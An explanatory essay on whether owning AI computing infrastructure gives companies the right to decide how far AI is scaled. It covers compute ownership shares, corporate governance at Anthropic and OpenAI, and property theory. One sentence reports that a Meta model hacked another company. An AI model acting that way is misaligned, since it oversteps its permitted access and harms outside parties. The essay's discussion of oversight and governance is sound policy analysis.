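# Should owning AI's computing infrastructure give the right to decide how far AI is scaled?

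## Who owns AI's computing power and who decides how it is used

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on very large amounts of computing power, and a handful of companies own most of it. People disagree about who should decide how much of that power goes into making AI more capable: the owners of the machines, the companies that train AI models on them, or the public and its institutions.

OpenAI, a leading developer, has sided with the public, at least in words. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Altman added on X that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming (post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence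 Control Question*, 2026). In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had similarly called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, though the company admitted then that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this.

For now, OpenAI decides for itself how far to scale its models. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it now wants common standards so that a cautious developer does not fall behind its rivals.

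### Compute and scaling

In AI, "compute" means the chips, data centers and electric power used to train and run models, and also the amount of calculation performed. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer.

Most current AI models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a cluster of chips runs data, much of it text from the internet, through the network and adjusts the weights step by step so that the network gets better at its task, such as predicting the next piece of a text. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training takes a huge amount of computation before a model is useful, while inference takes some more with every request, which adds up for a popular product. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*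 (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference on one side and research and training on the other.

Scaling means making AI more capable by using more compute to train it, to run it, or to do research that improves it. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data that passes through the network, so doubling both increases it about fourfold. A larger network can represent more complicated patterns, and more data gives it more to learn them from.

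Scaling became attractive because its returns have been fairly regular. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes general performance as improving predictably as developers apply more compute. Nothing guarantees that this observed pattern will continue, but developers have bet heavily on it. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable ones at a given time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a frontier training run uses 625 times as much compute as one four years earlier. The largest run in Epoch's published findings, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

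A model's capability depends on algorithms as well as compute, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose inventors worked with about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. Some specialized systems also perform impressively with far less compute than a frontier model needs.

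Still, computing power is easier to keep from others than AI's other ingredients, which matters for any argument about property. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but a chip sits in a particular building, and whoever holds the building can stop others from using it. Sastry and colleagues call this excludability. They add that large clusters are easy to detect, that computing power is easy to measure, and that very few companies can make the chips. They focus on what governments could do with these properties, but excludability is just as useful to a private owner.

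### Who owns the machines

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Companies that own data centers on this scale are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the same finding as "about two-thirds", up from roughly 60%, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

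The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Because the chips differ considerably in speed, Epoch converts their numbers into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing how many simple 8-bit operations each can perform per second at peak. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The speeds come from specification sheets, and real performance depends on the task.

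"Own" is also used more loosely here than in law. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the dataset behind the percentage, assigns chips to companies from sales disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, without strict legal criteria. Outside investors hold part of some data centers through joint ventures, and other data centers serve as collateral for loans. A significant minority of the world's chips falls under "Other", and Epoch AI does not explicitly model the number of smuggled chips in China. Nobody has published a full account of who holds legal title, which matters for any argument that title gives a right to decide how far AI is scaled.

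Google is the largest single owner, with around a quarter of the world's AI computing power, or some five million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes its lead to the chips it designs for itself. Meta had about a tenth. *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) credits the four hyperscalers other than Meta with 70% of the world total, but Epoch's 70% figure includes Meta. Without Meta, the four have about 60%.

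Other measures also show concentration, though they count different things. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University report in which nine companies control about 70% of the market for AI computing hubs. American companies run 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

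All these shares could shift quickly. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held through 2026, the chips in existence at the end of 2025 would provide less than a third of total capacity a year later.

### Who uses them

In its ownership figures, Epoch AI counts a rented chip as belonging to the company that rents it out. Those figures therefore don't show who trains and runs frontier models, which requires a separate count that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The table combines that count's estimates for five American developers with Epoch AI's information on whose hardware they mainly use.

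| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
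| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX (xAI at the time) |

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users in the table, own very little of the computing power they use. They rent the rest from providers such as CoreWeave, whose business is renting out AI chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies that own enormous fleets of chips, but the labs have to share them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that DeepMind can't use much of Google's compute because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products.

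The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers' combined share was probably less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. This estimate is quite uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how long chips wait between sale and installation, or how Google and Meta divide their fleets. Much of the remaining compute runs other systems, such as those that choose advertisements and posts for social media feeds. So a company can own a lot of AI compute and use only part of it to scale frontier models.

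AI labs may come to hold a much larger share of the world's compute. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The labs may also rent less of their compute. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, observes that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers", and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. For now, the company that owns the machines and the company that decides what to train on them are often different.

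### Four decisions

"How far to scale AI" covers at least four decisions, and different companies take them.

The companies that pay for data centers, mostly the hyperscalers, decide how much capacity to build. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, reports that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expect the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US economic output. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* adds up more than $3 trillion in future leases and purchases by Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years. The $3 trillion total is rough because some of the money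 is not for data centers and the companies report their commitments in different ways. Developers also influence construction as customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

The developer decides when to start a training run, even when it doesn't own the machines. OpenAI, which paused in September, and Anthropic both rent nearly all of theirs. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Developers also make many smaller decisions about scaling before the large final run that outsiders hear of. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on research and experiments rather than on such runs.

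The developer also decides how a model is used inside the company, whether before its release or without one. This internal deployment matters most when the model helps to build its own successor. If each successor does the same with more skill, the process is called recursive self-improvement, and the developer needs no customer's agreement to begin it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was unusually explicit about this choice in a manifesto that Goodman criticizes. He would put some compute into recursive self-improvement and the "significant majority" into people's individual goals. Goodman objects that the technology companies would set this split. She is hostile to the manifesto, but the passages she quotes support her on this point, since Meta makes the promise about where compute goes and can change it.

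Releasing a model is mainly up to its developer, which may sell access or publish the weights for anyone to download. When it sells access, cloud companies are often involved too, because they offer developers' models to their own customers on their own machines. OpenAI receives a share of the revenue when Microsoft does this, but Epoch AI points out that OpenAI has no operational control over the compute involved. Publishing the weights is practically irreversible, because a trained model is easy to copy and anyone with enough chips can then run it or train it further.

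### Ownership, control and authority

The company that owns a data center may not be the one that uses it. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and develops its own AI models through SpaceXAI. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site to its competitor Anthropic. Epoch AI gives the price as up to $15 billion a year. Asking who is "in charge" of Colossus 1 raises several questions, which are easier to separate by looking at a more ordinary building.

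When a restaurant rents a house, the landlord keeps legal title and may sell the house or let it to someone else when the lease runs out. The tenant runs the restaurant and decides every morning which ovens to light. A building inspector owns no part of the house and never cooks there, but she may order the ovens off if the gas line leaks, and both landlord and tenant ought to comply even if they think she is being overcautious.

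The landlord has *ownership*, which is legal title to a thing and the rights the law attaches to that title. The tenant has *control*, the practical ability to direct or stop the use of a thing. The inspector has *authority*, a right to make a decision that others ought to accept as settled. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, a burglar in the kitchen controls the ovens but has no right to them, and an inspector whom everybody ignores still has authority but no control.

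SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and leases computing power there to Anthropic, and how much control SpaceX keeps depends on the terms of the lease. When DeepMind trains a model in Google's data centers, Google both owns the hardware and uses it, so the two roles are easy to confuse. OpenAI owns little hardware but controls its own training runs. Altman's remark about society is best read as being about authority: his company can decide how far to scale AI, but he does not claim that everyone else must therefore accept its decision.

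Ownership brings some authority. A landlord is entitled to paint the front door green even if the neighbors dislike it, but hardly anyone thinks he is entitled to leave a gas line leaking. The disagreement over AI is largely about whether deciding to train a much more capable model is more like painting the door or leaving the leak.

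## The case for leaving the decision to owners

People who would leave the decision to owners think a training run is the owner's own business unless it harms somebody in a way the law already forbids. "Owner" has to include the developer here, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their machines. The view extends easily to renters, because an owner who may use a machine may also rent it out and let the renter choose what to run. Four independent arguments support this view.

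### Property and investment

One argument for leaving the decision to owners is that nobody will pay for a data center if someone else can later order it to stand idle. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Most of its cloud agreements cannot be canceled. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic will owe Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion "regardless of actual usage". If a public body forbade Anthropic's next training run, Anthropic would still owe the same amount.

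The risk of a ban on training larger models could discourage companies from building data centers. As an invented example, suppose a data center costs $10 billion. It will bring in $13 billion if the company may train the models it has planned, but only $4 billion if it has to rent out the chips for less demanding work. If the probability of a ban is *p*, the expected income in billions is 13(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, or 13 − 9*p*. This falls below the cost once *p* exceeds one third, and an investor who only wants to break even will then not fund the data center.

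The economist Harold Demsetz gave a more general account of what property is for in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967). His main example was the Montagnais beaver hunters of Labrador. When European traders began to buy furs, hunters killed more animals, and as long as anybody could hunt anywhere, a hunter who spared a beaver mostly left it for somebody else. Families with their own hunting grounds could let the animals breed and keep the benefit. Likewise, an AI company that decides how to use its own compute has a reason to weigh this year's training run against what the company will be worth in ten years.

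In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, whether or not the results are good. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up much richer than anyone else, but nobody has grounds for complaint, because every fan chose to pay. Similarly, Nvidia chose to sell its chips and investors chose to pay for them. A Nozickian may doubt that the public has done anything to acquire a say in how the chips are used.

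Both theories have a limit that matters greatly for AI. Demsetz valued property because it makes owners bear the harmful effects of what they do as well as enjoy the benefits. Shareholders of an AI company can lose only what they paid for their shares, so in a catastrophe strangers would bear most of the harm. Nozick wrote that owning a knife lets him leave it where he likes, but not in someone else's chest. He also allowed people to forbid some activities that only might hurt somebody, as long as they compensated those the ban disadvantaged.

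A defender of owners can reply that the developer should decide but be liable for any damage it does. Liability would cover many harms, since Anthropic, for example, was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price. It would not cover a disaster that bankrupts the company, or one that leaves nobody to sue.

The investment argument also goes too far if it means that investors must make the decision themselves. When Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, the public paid $81.3 billion for stock that left buyers unable to outvote the company's founders or the trust that appoints most of its directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic had warned buyers that its decisions might conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. They bought anyway, and the shares rose by about a third on the first day. Drug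 companies also spend heavily on medicines that a regulator may refuse to approve.

These investors knew beforehand who would decide, and for what purpose. Investors lack that knowledge when a government changes the rules after they have built. For AI, it is hard to write rules early because nobody knows what a model two years from now will be able to do. So the argument is strongest against sudden, unpredictable limits, and weaker against limits that a company can read before it builds. And if further scaling is dangerous, limiting it is worth some lost investment.

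### Dispersed knowledge

Even a public body with good intentions would have to know what the machines should be doing. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge that good economic decisions depend on. Much of it concerns particular times and places, and only the people on the spot have it. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, either because somebody has found a new use for it or because a mine has closed. The users of tin don't need to know which. They see a higher price and use less, and those who can most easily do without it cut back the most.

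Prices can allocate compute in much the same way. A drug company that finds a model saves it a year in the laboratory will bid more for chips, while a company that sells a chatbot may find that a smaller model answers its customers well enough, and bid less. No official has to decide between medicines and chatbots. Mark Zuckerberg would use prices to divide up Meta's own capacity. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that paying users of Meta's AI would get their compute through a "dynamic auction mechanism".

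Markets also discover uses that nobody had thought of. McGarry (2026) stresses this against OpenAI's proposals for democratic direction of AI in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for an American taxpayers' group. Entrepreneurs learn what a technology is good for by trying things, and they can't do so if they are limited to what politicians already consider desirable.

However, a price reflects only what somebody has to pay for. A developer pays for chips and electricity, but not the bystanders who share the risk of its next model. The closest thing to a market price for that risk would be an insurance premium. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic told investors the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure. The risk that worries people most therefore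 has no market price to guide the decision.

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted bans on poisonous substances and noted that factory smoke harms people who are not party to the factory's deals. Much scaling is also already planned. For example, Meta did not use an auction to set the split of its compute that Zuckerberg promises.

A regulator probably wouldn't know any better at first. The people who know how a new model behaved in training mostly work for its developer, and an agency would have to learn it from them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, which would give outsiders some of this knowledge. Mowshowitz judges on thezvi that neither has fully kept its promise, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. That supports Hayek's view that knowledge is hard to centralize,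 but a developer that withholds access can hardly use the regulator's ignorance as an argument against regulation.

Hayek's argument is strong on how to divide compute among drug development, chatbots and other uses, but much weaker on whether a particular model is too dangerous to train. That depends on facts that a few hundred people in one company may know and that prices don't convey to anyone else.

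### Several centers of power

McGarry worries even more about power than about knowledge. He argues that under what people call democratic control, whichever officials hold office make the decisions, and they have interests of their own. He follows Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, in treating associations and businesses as a barrier between the individual and the state.

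McGarry's example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic objected to the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Department designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. He considers this punitive and probably illegal, since the Department could have taken its business elsewhere. Anthropic was able to refuse because it controlled the model. If the government had owned the only frontier developer, the same refusal would have required an official to disobey his superiors.

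Zuckerberg wants to spread power much further. ThePrint describes *The Future Is for Everyone*, the manifesto he published on August 10, 2026, as a vision of "personal superintelligence," meaning advanced AI that works for each individual rather than for a few companies or governments. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* recounts his main thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he would win his cases whether or not he deserved to, but if everybody had one, courts would decide more fairly than they do today. Zuckerberg argues similarly that a single company with superintelligence would crush its competitors, and that widely shared defensive tools would protect everyone's computer systems. He also thinks people's values differ too much for any single benevolent superintelligence to serve them all.

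Zuckerberg told Axios that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks that others raise. Some of those risks involved Meta itself. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Meta model had hacked another company only days earlier. Zuckerberg also opposes any policy that would delay American models by even a month, because foreign models could get ahead in the meantime.

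Ellen Goodman replies that Zuckerberg's manifesto leaves out computing infrastructure. Everyone may get a personal agent, she points out, but all these agents will depend on the few companies that control the compute. For example, someone who wants to sue Meta might have a superintelligent lawyer that runs in Meta's data center. Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve this, because few people have enough chips to run a very large model. Goodman cites David Widder and co-authors, who argue that this scarcity undermines the claim that open models democratize AI. She also objects that Zuckerberg treats the government as the only real threat to liberty and asks people to trust companies like his.

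A defender of private owners might answer that Goodman is right about the manifesto, but that you can still move your lawyer to Google's data center. Owners compete for customers, and SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to a rival of its own AI lab. Under a state monopoly, you couldn't switch to another owner. Goodman's point supports opening up or dividing the ownership of compute, not having a public body decide how far to scale.

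Competition has a more serious weakness as a check on scaling. It restrains a company that overcharges because customers can leave, but bystanders can't leave a company that scales recklessly, and its rivals may respond by scaling faster. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic actor tends to decide for everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, about 9.6%.

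A single public decider could make the same mistake, and nobody outside it would have a comparable model to help them notice. But there are options besides five private deciders or one public one. Several companies can each keep the right to refuse while a public body has that right too. Fear of concentrated power is a good reason to oppose a state monopoly on frontier AI, but a much weaker reason to oppose a public veto. McGarry would probably answer that officials can use a veto to punish a company they dislike, and the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic shows that this fear is reasonable.

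### The Race to the Top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a different reason for wanting careful owners at the frontier: they can lead the others to improve. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting market pressure push rivals to copy it, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

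Amodei's main example is hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic over other companies partly because of a practice it has adopted, he asks the candidate to tell those companies so. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

This is Amodei's testimony about his own company, and he doesn't say how many practices spread this way. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects some candidates praise whatever they think will help them fit in at Anthropic. The promise about outside evaluators is easier to check. Anthropic made it first and OpenAI followed within weeks, so a rival did copy a safety practice. If Mowshowitz is right that both companies then gave evaluators less access than they promised, a practice can also spread in a weakened form.

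Amodei admits that while a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races at once, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. That is a poor trade if, as he believes, even the best current practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. He also reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

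Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits are so great. He adds that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier has reduced the danger overall depends on how much safer it has made other companies and how much it has hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Nobody has measured either, so his confidence in this record is hard to support or refute.

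The mechanism should also work better for some practices than for others. A company can publish a risk report without falling behind its rivals. If it delays a model by six months, its rivals gain six months and have little reason to delay their own. Amodei seems to recognize this, since he asks for legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. His argument gives careful owners an important role, but he doesn't conclude that they should make the final decision.

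On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei pledged to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, whatever the business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow frontier development alone. The pledge and this reading are compatible if Anthropic would hold back a model it considers unsafe, but would not slow down merely to give society more time while its rivals carry on.

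### How owners bind themselves

Amodei's pledge depends on him, and he may leave or investors may want him to break it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore written limits on their owners into their legal structures.

Both are public benefit corporations, which may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is fairly weak, because Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balance. Someone injured by a model may sue over the injury, but not over how little weight the directors gave his interests.

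The power to appoint directors is firmer. The table shows who holds it and what other powers go with it, based mainly on Anthropic's filing and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five trustees with no financial stake, who elect their successors | Elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors | No vote on most other stockholder matters |
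| Anthropic's Founder LLC | The seven co-founders, with one vote each | Cast 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, which decides the other three directors | Its special share lapses if too few founders remain |
| OpenAI Foundation | Eleven directors | Appoint and remove every director of the OpenAI company | Nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A committee within the Foundation | Require safety changes and halt a model's release | The chief executive makes the release decision first |

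At Anthropic, the companies that own the machines have little say through their shares. Google and Amazon each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, but Mowshowitz reports that they receive nonvoting stock. The public's shares carry 49.9% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so public shareholders would lose to united founders even if they all voted together. If fewer than three founders remain in the Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share disappears but the Trust keeps its board seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

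The Trust has no veto over a training run or a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust also can't dismiss Amodei directly and must act through the directors it elects. It does have a right to advance notice of certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

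A majority of seats also gives the Trust little control while one of them is empty. In early October 2026, the Trust had filled only three of its four seats, so the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others. Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties, so the Trust's directors could not have outvoted him on an ordinary matter if the other directors voted with him.

It is harder to establish whether anyone can overrule the Trust itself. A 2024 post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. By October 2026, loops could find no such provision in the amended certificate but suspected there was one in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the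 Trust. If he is right, the Trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than from the people who run the company. The founders also helped choose the first trustees.

OpenAI gives its nonprofit more formal power. After the October 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation owned only 26% of the company but could appoint and remove all of its directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) explains that a special share preserves this control even if the Foundation sells its whole stake. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee may stop a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This veto is clearer than any the Trust has, but it applies to releases. The committee can intervene in training and internal deployment only through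 its more general power over safety procedures.

Most of the Foundation directors who hold these powers also sit on the company board they are supposed to check. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, counts only two who do not: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for adding a second such director. He may attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

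OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board once used its strongest power, firing Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. A later independent review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. The board was legally entitled to dismiss him, but employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

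## The argument that ownership does not carry this authority

A company that owns a data center may sell it, lease it or leave it dark. Critics of the owners' position accept this but deny that the company thereby gains a right to decide for everyone how capable AI becomes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Decisions about scaling impose grave and partly irreversible consequences on people who had no part in them.
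2. Title to a machine entitles the owner to decide about the machine and to deal with people who consent, but not to bind third parties.
3. Power over third parties needs a justification of its own.
4. Therefore, ownership alone does not settle who decides how far to scale AI.

The conclusion is only that ownership by itself does not entitle companies to decide how far AI is scaled. They could own every chip in the world and make every decision about scaling without contradicting it, as long as something else entitled them to decide. For example, they might know best, or a legislature might have given them the job. Nozick already grants the second premise in his example of the knife.

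### People outside the deal

Very few people decide how far AI is scaled. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, lists the boards, managers and engineers of a small number of companies and, "in a formal sense", their shareholders. Everyone else can only react to their decisions or try to limit them. He expects the effects to reach well beyond the companies' customers. For instance, if AI replaces a large share of workers, governments that fund schools and hospitals from income tax will lose revenue, because neither the unemployed nor the machines pay it.

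Other possible consequences are much worse. Most of the people harmed in the kind of uninsurable catastrophe that Anthropic described to investors would never have signed anything with the company.

People can accept that AI affects outsiders without believing it will cause a catastrophe. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) rejects both the hope that AI will solve every problem and the fear that it will wipe out humanity. He thinks the important conflicts are between groups of people who want different things. For example, an employer may use AI to screen out job applicants who seem likely to join a union, and those applicants lose even if the system works perfectly.

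Kasy also gives an example of how a company can harm outsiders even when every contract it signs is voluntary. Suppose a health insurer wants to learn which publicly visible traits predict a disease. It asks volunteers for their medical data and protects them with differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to the results that nobody can tell whether a particular person took part. Each volunteer can therefore join without risk. The insurer learns which traits predict the disease and then refuses to cover anybody who has them, including people who never gave it any data. Individual property rights in data would not have helped these people.

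Exposing people to a risk is already a way of affecting them. Someone who stores dynamite in his cellar endangers his neighbors even if it never explodes. The next large training run likewise exposes people to risk, although nobody knows how grave its consequences will be and defenders of owners can dispute the more alarming estimates.

### What an owner owns

In a 1961 essay, the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré listed eleven "standard incidents" of ownership that most legal systems share, and *Ownership and Possession* reproduces the list. The owner may possess the thing, use it, manage it (decide who else uses it and how), take the income from it, and consume or sell it. The law protects him from losing it against his will, lets him pass it on, and sets no expiry date on his right. He may not use it harmfully, and his creditors may seize it. When a lesser right such as a lease ends, whatever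 it covered returns to the owner.

Different parties can easily hold different ownership rights over the same thing. Anthropic can use the chips at Colossus 1 for as long as its contract lasts, while SpaceX collects the rent and gets the chips back afterwards. Honoré's list of the rights and duties of ownership does not include a right to decide what risks strangers should run, and its ban on harmful use counts against such a right.

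According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reject the view of ownership as a bundle of rights and argue that a single feature, such as exclusion or use, is the essence of property. The argument about AI holds on either view. If property is essentially a right to exclude, SpaceX may keep people out of its building, but that right does not determine what SpaceX may do to people outside it.

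Owners can reply that "harmful use" in Honoré's list means whatever the law classes as harmful, and that training a very large model is an ordinary lawful use until a court or legislature decides otherwise. That is a fair reading, but it lets someone else set the limits of the owner's freedom, which is most of what the critics want to establish.

### Property as power over people

The philosopher Morris Cohen argued in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that property, like government, gives some people power over others. A feudal baron who owned land also held a court on it and decided whom his wards could marry. Modern owners no longer have the court, but Cohen thought they kept a good deal of the power. He argued that a property right is a relation between the owner and other people with regard to a thing, and that its essence is the right to exclude them. If my neighbor needs something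 I legally own, he needs my consent, and I can ask for something in return. In Cohen's biblical example, Jacob must serve Laban because Laban controls the daughters and cattle Jacob wants.

Four years earlier, Robert Hale had worked out the same idea in more detail in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He was replying to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who believed that a government protecting property only stops people from using force against owners. Hale pointed out that the law also forbids strangers to take an owner's goods peacefully. The owner can lift this ban whenever he likes and charge for doing so, as in the trivial case of someone paying five cents for permission to eat a bag of peanuts.

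Hale's main example was a worker without money. No law forbids him to eat, but property law forbids him to eat any existing food without its owner's consent. To grow his own food or make things to sell, he would need land or equipment that someone else owns. So he works for an employer, on terms that depend on how badly each of them needs the other. Hale called this coercion, but insisted that he did not mean the word as a criticism.

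A university laboratory that needs a hundred thousand chips is in roughly Jacob's position, and so is a startup that rents from a cloud company with AI models of its own. Cohen and Hale therefore help to explain the power that compute owners gain from being able to withhold something people need. But a fisherman in Chile who has never used AI and needs nothing from Anthropic is still exposed to the danger from a badly judged training run.

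In one respect the fisherman is worse off than Hale's worker, because he has nothing to withhold that an AI company would miss. Hale stressed that workers can withhold their labor and customers their cash, which limits what an owner can demand of them.

Cohen's discussion of the limits of property applies more directly to the fisherman. He argued that if owners could make whatever noise, smells or danger of fire they liked, property in general would become worthless, because nobody could enjoy his own. Restrictions on harmful use therefore help make property worth having. He also noted that people can take the profits from a business and leave others "to stand the coming losses", which fits the worry about shareholders who can lose no more than they invested.

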